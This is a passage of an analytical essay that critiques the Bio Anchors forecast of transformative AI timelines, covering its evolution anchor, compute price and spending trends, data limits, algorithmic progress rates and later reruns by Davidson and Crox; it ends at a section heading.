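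People who don't accept self-indication get their best evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Observers must find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they may not find it anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still developed memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of elephants separated from ours about 100 million years ago, and those of crows about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

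Evolution on Earth seems to have needed little luck to get from simple worms to fairly clever animals, but luck may have mattered before or after that stretch. Shulman describes three remaining possibilities in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or the step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be very hard. The common ancestor may also have happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, without which people would not be here.

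Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Nervous systems appeared only once in the lineages that Shulman and Bostrom compare. The octopus might also be clever in a way that doesn't lead to general intelligence, just as a chess program can beat every human without being close to it.

Convergent evolution therefore rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could be hard to evolve. In the review by Ahuja and Schmidt, the adjustment for luck ranges from zero to six orders of magnitude. Both numbers come from the researcher Ege Erdil, who started from the economist Robin Hanson's model of how often civilisations that spread through space arise. In the median case, only one planet in 10^20 produces such a civilisation. Erdil's adjustment is much smaller than a factor of 10^20,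 partly because many separate short searches are far less useful than one longer search.

The argument for not adjusting the estimate is that improbable steps should be spread fairly evenly through Earth's history. In Hanson's model, the last one would have been around 300 million years ago. The abilities that set humans apart emerged in the last 10 million years, which suggests that they didn't require such a step. But Cotra's count begins with the first neurons, twice as long ago as Hanson's last step, so a rerun of evolution from that point would also have to get past it.

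### A second estimate from sunlight

Erdil also proposed a way to estimate evolution's computation without counting neurons. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so the energy available on Earth limits how many bits living things could have processed.

The Earth absorbs and re-emits about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, close to that of outer space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so this energy could erase about 10^47 bits a year. Erdil then makes several reductions:

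- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin
- two or three because each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five because real systems are much less efficient than the limit
- two or three because most of the energy never contributed to evolution

He ends up with about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. That is 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

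Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's limit with a measured efficiency. They assume that the human brain does more computation per joule than the average process on Earth, so converting the Earth's energy at the brain's rate should still give an upper limit. They repeat the calculation using the whole body's energy use. Their upper limits are 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10^40 using the body, slightly below Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses are lower, between 10^37 and 10^38.

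The method as they describe it gives a much larger number than their upper limit of 6 × 10^40 FLOP, so the two unrelated methods don't agree as closely as that limit suggests. At 4 × 10^24 joules a year, the total over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Multiplying the two gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times their limit. They must have counted only a tiny part of the Earth's energy or assumed a much less efficient brain. With Erdil's reduction for energy that didn't contribute to evolution, the result is between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP, which is close to his own estimate. The method therefore seems to support his figure better than Cotra's.

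Ahuja and Schmidt developed their approach part-time over two months and posted it as a draft. They warn that converting energy to FLOP in this way "might be fundamentally flawed". They also point out that it doesn't limit the compute needed to simulate an environment, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself, which happens without any calculation.

### A limit too high to matter

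The objections so far are that 10^41 FLOP may be too low to be a limit. Adam Shimi, the alignment researcher who described evolution and AI research as two different searches, has the opposite complaint. In a comment on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says Yudkowsky would probably agree that the compute needed to simulate evolution is an upper bound, provided the simulation captures everything relevant, because anyone with that much compute could get AGI by running it. But Shimi thinks the number would be "so vastly large", and so uncertain because of the level of detail, that it would be no use for estimating timelines.

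Karnofsky answered that evolution is a minor part of Bio Anchors and mainly an upper bound. He also repeated that even this anchor implies roughly a 50% chance of TAI this century. A limit that high can still be informative for someone who thinks TAI is centuries away. A forecaster who starts with Davidson's 20% by 2100 would have to raise it substantially even if she accepted only the most demanding anchor.

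Shimi's complaint is fairer for people who already expect transformative AI within a few decades. In 2020, the limit was 18 orders of magnitude above the largest training run, so it can't help anyone choose between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2045.

His point about the level of detail also creates a problem for Karnofsky's answer. The 50% applies to a requirement of about 10^41 FLOP. If a safe limit is 10^47 or higher, the probability of reaching it this century is lower, and Karnofsky doesn't say by how much.

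### The limit after the objections

Each objection can be written as a number of orders of magnitude to add to Cotra's figure or take away from it. Let m stand for the computation that the count misses, s for the luck that a rerun would have to make up for, and g for the savings from a better search than natural selection. Then

limit = 10^(41 + m + s − g) FLOP.

The table combines some of the figures above. Erdil's energy estimate corresponds to m = 4, and simulating every atom to m = 19.

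| Assumptions | m | s | g | Limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's count, with people no better than evolution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10^41 |
| Energy estimate, no luck, modest savings | 4 | 0 | 5 | 10^40 |
| Energy estimate, much luck, modest savings | 4 | 6 | 5 | 10^46 |
| Energy estimate, much luck, larger savings | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10^41 |
| Every atom simulated, no luck, larger savings | 19 | 0 | 10 | 10^50 |

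The last row seems implausible. AI systems have learned to see, play games and write without atom-level simulation, so there is little reason to think the remaining abilities require it. Without that row, the limit is within about five orders of magnitude of 10^41, and the savings matter as much as the missing computation. AI systems have succeeded with tiny fractions of evolution's compute, which suggests that the savings are large, perhaps larger than any in the table. This is the best reason to keep 10^41 as a soft upper limit, even though the count behind it is probably too low.

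Relying on g also changes what supports the limit. Shulman and Bostrom note that if researchers are good enough at finding clever tricks, they could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, which would make the argument from evolution unnecessary. The more a defender relies on g, the closer she gets to that position. Her confidence then comes from the record of machine learning, and the calculation based on worms adds little support.

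Hard Intelligence is the only possibility that no reasonable value of g can offset, because a blind search would almost never succeed. Even then, researchers could examine a working brain, which evolution could not do. One commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* suggested that they might "copy evolution's homework". They might then need far less than 10^41 FLOP, but how much less would depend on what they learned from the brain, not on how much computation evolution used.

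## From a limit on compute to a limit on dates

Even if 10^41 FLOP would certainly be enough to train TAI with 2020 methods, the latest date still depends on when the money, data, training environments and skills are available. Let T_c be the year when the compute becomes affordable, T_o the year when the last of the other ingredients is ready, and d the time it takes to train and test the system. Then

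latest date = max(T_c, T_o) + d.

Cotra's projections cover only T_c. If T_o is later, cheaper compute doesn't bring the latest date forward at all.

### Eighteen orders of magnitude

AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP was about the most that anyone had spent on a training run by 2020, so the evolution anchor was 18 orders of magnitude away. If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, the gap closes in

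18 ÷ log10(g) years.

Astral Codex Ten puts g at 3.6 for the growth that Cotra's report implied and 10.7 for the growth in Epoch AI's later data. The gap closes in about 32 years (2052) at the lower value and in 17.5 years (2037) at the higher one. The 2052 date matches Cotra's overall median only by coincidence, since her median depends on all the anchors.

Both dates illustrate what would happen if growth continued at a constant rate, but neither rate could plausibly last that long. Epoch AI's yearly growth factor of 10.7 combines a factor of 3.6 from more physical compute with a factor of 3 from better algorithms. After 17.5 years, physical compute alone would reach about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. At the price Cotra projects for 2037, that would cost around $42 trillion, twice US GDP in 2020.

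Cotra's own date for the evolution anchor is much later because of her ceilings on spending, prices and algorithmic gains. Maximum spending eventually grows only as fast as the largest economy, at 3% a year, and prices stop falling after about 50 years. For the evolution anchor, she assumes that algorithms halve the requirement every two years, but only until they have reduced it by five orders of magnitude. Her rounded inputs give roughly these figures:

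| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 1,000 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2060 | $690 billion | 6.6 × 10^21 | 100,000 | 4.5 × 10^38 |
| 2080 | $1.2 trillion | 10^23 | 100,000 | 1.2 × 10^40 |
| 2100 | $2.2 trillion | 10^23 | 100,000 | 2.2 × 10^40 |

By 2100, spending has contributed about 6.3 orders of magnitude, falling prices 6 and better algorithms 5, for a total of 17.3 of the 18 required. The remaining 0.7 would have to come from economic growth, which at 3% a year would take until about 2150. By then each further order of magnitude takes 78 years, compared with about two and a half years in the 2030s.

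The algorithmic ceiling matters most here. If, by mid-century, better methods reduced the requirement by eight orders of magnitude instead of five, 10^41 FLOP would become affordable around 2055. Cotra says she did very little research on algorithmic progress, and recent data cast doubt on her ceilings. For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, she allows three orders of magnitude in total. At Epoch AI's rate of a factor of 3 a year, progress would reach that ceiling by 2026. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a rough estimate of about a factor of 4 a year, based on the Qwen family of language models. Progress on today's language models may not carry over to TAI, but these rates make a ceiling of three orders of magnitude look too low.

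### What the evolution anchor leaves open

Karnofsky quotes a roughly 50% chance of TAI this century for the evolution anchor, which is consistent with its central compute requirement being just out of reach in 2100. Someone who believed only in this anchor would have about even odds that the compute is affordable by then. If she also gave a 70% chance that everything else would be ready, her probability of TAI by 2100 would be 35%, and her median date would be after 2100. The anchor is a good argument against a forecast of 5% by 2100, but it can't rule out very long timelines on its own.

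The smaller anchors matter much more for setting a latest date this century. Under Cotra's ceilings, the central requirement of the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in the mid-2040s, and that of the long-horizon anchor, 10^38 FLOP, in the early 2060s. The evolution anchor's requirement, 10^41 FLOP, is only a thousand times larger than the long-horizon one, but it becomes affordable almost 90 years later because growth in affordable compute has nearly stopped by then.

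If 10^38 FLOP is enough, developers would have nearly four decades between the early 2060s and 2100 to find whatever else was missing. Karnofsky assumes people will use this time to improve algorithms, gather data and build AI into the economy. He calls 2100 "about as far out as I could tell a reasonable-seeming story for". Cotra's point about routes that need less compute also supports his argument.

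None of this comes from biology, and a long period of research is only moderate evidence by itself. Davidson's 20% probability by 2100 is based on little else and is below Karnofsky's minimum of one third, so Karnofsky needs the compute projections to make up the difference.

Forecasters who doubt the step from compute to TAI can give estimates far below his minimum. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected predictions from 169 people, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) put the superforecasters' predictions about prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and got a 35% chance that the compute for TAI would be affordable by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%.

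Part of that gap comes from the survey's definition, which required world output to rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Hadshar also doubts that the superforecasters would accept Cotra's compute requirements. But they clearly saw affordable compute as little reason to expect that TAI would follow.

### Prices and budgets

Cotra regards her hardware forecast as the least reliable part of her report. She says that a conversation with an expert could easily change her mind, and that the forecast is murky after about 2040. She assumes that the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, a compromise between a faster long-run rate and a slower recent one. AI Impacts found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over a quarter of a century, which means the price halved every 14 months. From 2008 to 2018, it halved every three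 to four years. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from chips designed for deep learning.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that this is too optimistic. Its author expects the price of compute to halve every three to four years or more slowly, and thinks there is about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too high. The author also argues that nobody gets close to rerunning evolution this century under Cotra's conservative inputs. He or she still accepts that the report is a useful answer to people who think AI is centuries away.

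The halving time affects mid-century dates much more than the total fall in compute prices by 2100, which depends more on where prices stop falling. The superforecasters' predictions imply one halving every 4.1 years. If that continued for 80 years, prices would fall by a factor of about 700,000, almost as far as in Cotra's forecast. But by 2050 they would fall by a factor of only 160, compared with 4,000 in hers.

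Early evidence on the price level favours Cotra. She first based her estimate on an older chip, rental prices that large companies don't pay, and a low rate of use. In 2022 she corrected these and raised her forecast for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, almost ten times the original. Epoch AI estimates that by 2023 the actual figure had passed both this forecast and the superforecasters' much lower one. But a one-time tenfold gain moves the date by only a few years, and it doesn't show how long prices will keep falling.

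The superforecasters differ most from Cotra on spending. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, with the cost doubling every 8.4 years after that. At this pace it would reach about $19 billion in 2100, less than a hundredth of her ceiling. Cotra started from what companies could afford. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and she thought a large technology company might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion for such a project. Since the whole project could cost two to ten times as much as its final training run, she estimated roughly $100 billion for that run in 2040. She based her long-term ceiling of 1% of GDP on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's American GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

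With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 and a 60% chance that the compute is affordable by 2100. Their most conservative inputs lower that chance to 31%, just below Karnofsky's minimum. But the slow spending growth they assume contributes most to these late dates, and it starts from a figure that was already too low in 2023. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with more or less predicting the data centre boom that followed.

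### Factories and energy

CeSIA points out that physical, thermodynamic or economic constraints will eventually stop the growth in compute. The cost of chip factories may be one such constraint. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* who works in the semiconductor industry notes that the cost of a leading factory doubles roughly every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. A factory that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost 1% of world output in the late 2040s and all of it by about 2080.

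Another commenter replied that newer factories also produce much more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady, and that companies could build smaller factories if money ran short. The first commenter answered that shrinking a factory cuts its output by more than its cost. Keeping factories at a constant share of the economy might slow progress by a factor of six, which would lengthen a halving time of three and a half years to about 20. Prices would then fall only sixteenfold by 2100. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that cheaper compute depends entirely on more expensive factories, whereas some recent gains came from specialised designs and less precise arithmetic. But even a milder slowdown would put the evolution anchor out of reach this century.

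Energy also limits how much computation a dollar can buy. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules. To deliver 10^23 FLOP for a dollar, as Cotra assumes from about 2070, a computer would need to perform almost 3 × 10^15 FLOP per joule even if the hardware were free. That is more than 50 times the brain's efficiency on her central estimate. It is still within Landauer's limit, which, with Erdil's allowance for erasures, permits between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule at room temperature.

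Her price is therefore physically possible, but it requires machines far more efficient than brains. A project that spent half of its $2.2 trillion on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would also use 11,000 terawatt-hours, over a third of what the world now generates in a year.

### Whether the forecast restates Moore's Law

The blogger nostalgebraist, as summarised by Astral Codex Ten, objected more generally that Cotra's elaborate model adds little to the assumption that Moore's Law will continue. Moore's Law strictly concerns the number of transistors on a chip, but here it means the falling price of compute. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, including enough to simulate evolution. The conclusion that TAI becomes affordable this century would then mostly repeat what Cotra assumed about hardware.

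Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth first. If hardware keeps improving, the model is still useful for calculating when the compute becomes affordable. He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before Moore's Law breaks down, in which case the objection won't matter much.

The comparison with a meteor is too generous to Cotra, because a meteor is very unlikely, while a slowdown in hardware was already under way when she wrote. Luu found in *Futurist predictions* that many earlier futurists went wrong by extrapolating Moore's Law with great confidence, even when undergraduate courses taught that it was running into trouble. A small, lasting change in an exponential rate makes a very large difference over several decades.

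Nostalgebraist's own figures better show how much the model's result depends on hardware. With Cotra's full hardware forecast, the model gives a 78% chance that the compute is affordable by 2100. If prices fall by a factor of only about 900, the chance is 52%. If computers never get cheaper than in 2020, it is still 34%, because budgets grow and algorithms improve.

Hardware therefore accounts for more than half of the 78%, but the model doesn't depend on it completely. The 34% is almost exactly Karnofsky's minimum probability for TAI by 2100, though it covers only affordable compute. The evolution anchor depends much more on hardware than the model as a whole does. At 2020 prices, the largest budget of 2100 would buy about 2 × 10^34 effective FLOP, several million times less than that anchor requires. Karnofsky's remark about affording as much computation as all animals in history is open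 to nostalgebraist's objection in a way that his minimum probability isn't.

### Data and environments

In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, the user greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, argues that missing datasets and environments need far more than the brief adjustment Cotra suggests.

GPT-3 was a lucky case, he writes, because the internet contained a vast amount of text and predicting the next word was an obvious way to use it. Nobody knows whether such text contains enough information to teach everything TAI would need. For example, some of it comes from physics textbooks with answers at the back, so a model that learned physics would predict those answers better. But there may be too few such examples for a model to learn physics from them, and researchers had no good test of whether it had. He thought language researchers had made almost no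 progress on new kinds of training data in ten years. If ordinary text didn't contain enough information, more compute wouldn't help much.

Kokotajlo answered that money can buy most kinds of data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build environments and collect data. It would need to succeed at only one transformative task. General intelligence can also develop from the experience of a single lifetime, as it does in people. He thought Cotra had already allowed for a severe shortage of data in the 10% probability she reserves for requirements beyond all the anchors. Readers who found 10% too low could change it to 25% in her spreadsheet.

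greghb replied that people need little data to learn because evolution has already shaped their brains, whereas a new neural network starts with nothing comparable. He also suspected that data seem easy to buy only because researchers have concentrated on tasks for which that is true.

Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of these points. He called the objection one of the most compelling against Bio Anchors and stronger than the points Yudkowsky had focused on. He also doubted that there are many tasks that would each transform the world if a machine could do them, because such transformations should then have been more common in history.

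He kept his estimates anyway. Once compute is plentiful and data are scarce, he expects researchers and investors to turn to data, and they would have decades to make progress. Companies could record how researchers and contractors work, or design products that collect useful data. Automating science and engineering might be enough for TAI, and people already do much of that work on computers.

These answers suit short tasks better than long ones. Under Cotra's formula, a brain-sized model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. With the long horizon, each represents about a year of subjective experience. Everyone alive today would need roughly 80,000 years to live through that much, so no workforce could record it. A developer would have to generate nearly all of it in simulation, and simulating the world around the model would take compute beyond the 10^38 FLOP. If TAI needs such long horizons,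 T_o could easily be later than T_c. If it doesn't, a method that needs less compute is more likely to arrive before anyone attempts the full training run.

Some of the superforecasters expected data to limit progress almost immediately. In 2022 one team argued that there wasn't enough text to properly train models with much more than 100 billion parameters, so developers would build smaller models and use less compute. Spending on the largest training runs passed the tournament's median forecast for 2024 within about a year. A shortage of data had not stopped progress by the time of Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, when AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and were close to managing tasks that take a day.

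It may still have changed the direction of progress. Newport describes a turn after 2024 from larger text-trained models to post-training. Ordinary text began to give smaller gains, as greghb feared, and developers put their effort into other kinds of training, as Karnofsky predicted. Reasoning training works best when a program can check the answer, and the largest gains since GPT-4 have come in mathematics and programming, where this is often possible and developers can produce checkable problems in large numbers. It is much harder to produce good feedback on whether a research programme was worth starting or a company made the right investment, because the answer may take years to appear and nobody can rerun the decision.

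## What stating the assumptions openly made possible

Karnofsky's second defence of Bio Anchors is that it makes disagreements concrete, which would be useful even if none of its limits held. Someone who expects TAI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2070 can otherwise do little more than compare impressions. If both use Cotra's model, they can find the input they disagree on and look for evidence about it. Algorithmic progress is a good test of this defence, because Cotra's figure was far too low and other people eventually replaced it.

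### Keeping the model without the anchors

Cotra shared her calculation as a spreadsheet, so readers can change any part of it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson describes the core of Bio Anchors as a model with three factors and calls the first, the distribution of compute requirements, the most subjective. Only this factor uses biology. A reader who rejects the anchors can replace them with another distribution and keep Cotra's trends in algorithms, prices and spending.

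Kokotajlo sets the six anchors aside and enters his own distribution, with much more probability on small requirements. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online discussion Yudkowsky started in December 2025, quotes an old comment in which Kokotajlo likens the framework to a proper climate model. Karnofsky had rejected that comparison, but Kokotajlo thinks the framework assumes very little. For instance, someone who worries more about data than compute can replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. Kokotajlo recalls getting a median of about 2030 when he adjusted each input to his own views.

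Yudkowsky asked why people don't admit "that the intuition comes first" if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

A model that can give two dates 20 years apart can't count as evidence for either one. But the gap has to come from particular inputs, and researchers can measure some of these. The rate at which algorithms improve is easier to check than the compute needed for a system that doesn't exist yet, which nobody can measure.

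### A rate from image classifiers

Cotra took her rate mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, and Astral Codex Ten reprints her account of it. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched the accuracy that AlexNet, an early deep network, reached in 2012 on a standard set of photographs. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, and the six results fit a trend in which the FLOP needed halves about every 16 months. The study also showed that, on the same hardware, software for a family of optimisation problems doubled in speed every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

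Cotra knew of one other attempt to measure such progress, a 2013 survey of six fields by Katja Grace. Cotra didn't examine it closely because most of it predated the deep learning boom. Christiano told her the survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then chose slower rates than the image study implied. Researchers can work directly on a benchmark for classifying photographs, but they can't work directly on the cost of training a transformative model, since none exists. Improvements have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also need progress in vision, language and movement together. The anchors got different rates, each with a ceiling on the total gain:

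| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 100 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 |

Having researched this input least, Cotra expected many readers to change it, and some to prefer faster progress.

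Epoch AI's later figure for language models, a factor of 3 a year, is a halving time of less than eight months. Cotra's two-year halving time is a factor of 1.4 a year. Her adjustment from 16 months, a factor of 1.7 a year, to two years accounts for about a quarter of the gap in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from her choice of evidence. As Astral Codex Ten explains, later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already found the simplest improvements.

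### How much the rate matters

The earlier example of a 10^33 FLOP requirement shows how a different rate would have changed Cotra's dates. The table leaves her price and spending trends unchanged.

| Requirement halves every | Gain per year | Affordable with no ceiling on gains | Affordable with gains capped at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.3 | late 2039 | late 2039 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | late 2035 | mid-2037 |
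| 7.6 months | 3 | mid-2030 | mid-2037 |

Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by more than nine years, but only if the ceiling on that progress is also removed. With the ceiling in place, algorithms reach their limit long before the budget is large enough, and the date moves by just over two years. A critic who changed only the rate in Cotra's spreadsheet could have concluded that algorithmic progress hardly mattered.

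Astral Codex Ten says that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. That is right if the correction covers both the rate and the ceiling. The medium-horizon anchor's central requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would then become affordable around 2032 rather than in the mid-2040s.

### The critics who noticed

Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast mostly restated Moore's Law. He also questioned Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress in passing, pointing out that it rested on one paper about image classifiers. He thought readers had little reason to trust the number, but didn't claim that progress would be faster than she assumed. He praised her for admitting how little research she had done and wished more people would do the same, but thought she had spent her time on the wrong things.

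Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he was writing about two years after her report and had more data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treats the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed, when they are uncertain and can change. The dates in the table above are almost a decade apart even with the requirement held fixed, so a model with a range of rates would have put more probability on early dates.

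*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the medians for Cotra's own alternative settings as 2040 with aggressive inputs and 2090 with conservative ones. Even the aggressive median is ten years later than the date Kokotajlo got by changing her inputs.

The critics could find the weak input because Cotra had pointed them to it, which supports Karnofsky's view. Their warnings had little immediate effect, though. In his 2023 model, Davidson still assumed that algorithms improved by only about 30% a year.

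### Rerunning Davidson's model

Davidson's model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, extends Bio Anchors by replacing Cotra's fixed trends with economic growth models in which research spending drives progress. It also allows AI to automate some of the work, including AI research, before AGI arrives. His best guess is that AI that can do all cognitive tasks requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the framework covers only improvements to current machine-learning methods, so it shares the premise about those methods that Yudkowsky rejected.

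John Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, reran this model with newer data. The interactive version had predicted AI able to automate the whole economy around 2040. Crox made two separate changes:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Using Epoch AI's data, Crox replaces yearly growth of about 2.5 times with about 12 times, a factor of 4 from physical compute and 3 from algorithms. Astral Codex Ten makes the same comparison in slightly different terms, with figures of 3.6 and 10.7. The starting figure of 2.5 fits Cotra better than 3.6 does, since her long-run trends multiply to just under 2.5.

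Crox describes the new growth as five times faster, but this exaggerates its effect on dates. Effective compute takes two and a half years to grow tenfold at 2.5 times a year and about 11 months at 12 times a year, so a given gap closes 2.7 times as fast.

Crox also changed the amount of compute required for full automation. Davidson had assumed 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods, which is between Cotra's central figures for the medium and long horizons. Crox started instead from what AI could already do. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that training them had taken about 10^27 effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute. Starting from 2.5%, a little over five remain, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

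Finally, Crox built three scenarios in a separate spreadsheet. In the central one he assumed that compute growth would slow, because training budgets would otherwise approach a trillion dollars. Full automation comes in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one and in 2035 in the conservative one. His overall figure of 2030 is the mean. In Davidson's model, Epoch AI's numbers only bring the date to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to those numbers alone.

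Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. His best evidence is a set of research engineering tasks from the testing organisation METR, on which the leading models of late 2024 matched people who had worked for about four hours. He considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable, and says a true value of 0.25% or 15% would change the result substantially. The 2.5% is still a guess, but people can test it against existing systems, which they couldn't do with a guess about a brain-sized network.

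Even the growth rate for algorithms is less certain than it looks. Crox notes that Epoch AI had few data points, combined different tests and couldn't separate the effect of better methods from that of better training data. Some methods also help only at a large scale. The Transformer outperforms older networks at the size of today's models but does worse when both are small, so a single yearly multiplier may not describe progress well. Crox's conservative scenario uses a factor of 1.5 a year, half of Epoch AI's. A comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, by contrast, reports large gains. It credits one new training technique with halving the compute needed, and cites a language test on which better methods reduced compute more than tenfold.

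Crox's update is much the sort of exchange Karnofsky hoped for. Crox could keep Davidson's equations, change two inputs and report what each change did. The update keeps Cotra's way of comparing a requirement with a budget, but little of the biology. Its growth rates come from measurements of the AI industry, and its new requirement comes from the abilities of existing models.

Defenders of the framework also disagree about what went wrong. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thinks Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out AI's help with AI research. Scott Alexander instead blames her rate of algorithmic progress, because he thought in 2026 that AI's help had barely begun to have an effect. When Davidson added this help to his model, the median moved about ten years earlier, so both problems matter. How much each contributed to the error depends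 on how much AI had sped up research by 2026.

### The case for throwing the estimate away

Yudkowsky objects to repairs of this kind. In his 2021 critique he argued that surrounding an unsound starting estimate with many alternative calculations makes it seem more authoritative than it is, and that it should be discarded instead. In December 2025 he added that a forecaster does better by saying "I don't know" than by "saying a bunch of wrong stuff". He probably wouldn't have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the report obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on, though he couldn't imagine anyone building something sound on it.

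Cotra's range of results gives his argument some force. More calculations help only if they vary the assumptions that turn out to matter, and all of Cotra's results shared weaknesses that only a few critics noticed. Yet the six anchors and medians from 2040 to 2090 could easily lead a reader to believe that the report covered every reasonable view.

Discarding the estimate also has a drawback, because people rarely replace it with real uncertainty. Alexander says that most of the bad-faith critics of Bio Anchors went from "the model could be wrong" to "there is nothing to worry about", although a wrong model can just as easily predict AI too late. The error in the rate of algorithmic progress pushed the forecast in that direction.

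Shimi complained, in his exchange with Karnofsky, that the method assumes more than it concludes. To derive a date from the brain's computation, a reader has to accept that this computation is a good guide to the size of a network, that the scaling laws hold over many orders of magnitude, and that effective compute is a meaningful quantity. A reader who accepts all this can calculate a date, but the calculation gives no one else a reason to accept the assumptions.

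The comparison between brains and networks is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. A researcher who had worked at CHAI, an academic AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, examines it in the December 2025 thread. The comparison assumes that the gap between natural and artificial designs is roughly the same across fields at any given time, so if human engineers are behind nature by some factor in several known cases, they should be about as far behind in building minds. The written support for this was an eight-page document, which the researcher considers small and fragile.

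The same researcher lists what would make the argument more convincing. Its defenders would have to decide in advance which measures to compare, and explain why they match brain size to network size instead of comparing the compute used in training. They would also need more examples and more precise estimates, and they could repeat the comparison with the technology of 1950 or 2000. If the gap is similar in different fields at every date, engineers should have been catching up with nature at similar rates in all of them, which historians of technology could check.

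Finally, a theory should explain why the pattern holds. The researcher sketches one in which evolution and human engineering are both far from the best possible design. How well each performs might then depend mostly on how much search it has done, and only a little on the field. This would apply only to qualities that both were optimizing.

None of this work is as urgent as updating a growth rate, and the researcher thought Davidson's project was a better use of scarce time. So an assumption can be open to inspection for years without anyone testing it. The researcher still considers the Bio Anchors approach a poor way to predict timelines, but better than the alternatives.

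Another participant objected that an implausible argument shouldn't move anyone much, even if it is the best available, because it adds one detailed but unlikely hypothesis to many that nobody has thought of yet. The researcher answered that someone with almost no information can reasonably learn a lot from a weak argument, as long as it has some connection to reality. But the researcher also thought that adopting the resulting distribution directly would usually be a mistake.

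### Whether the median guided funding

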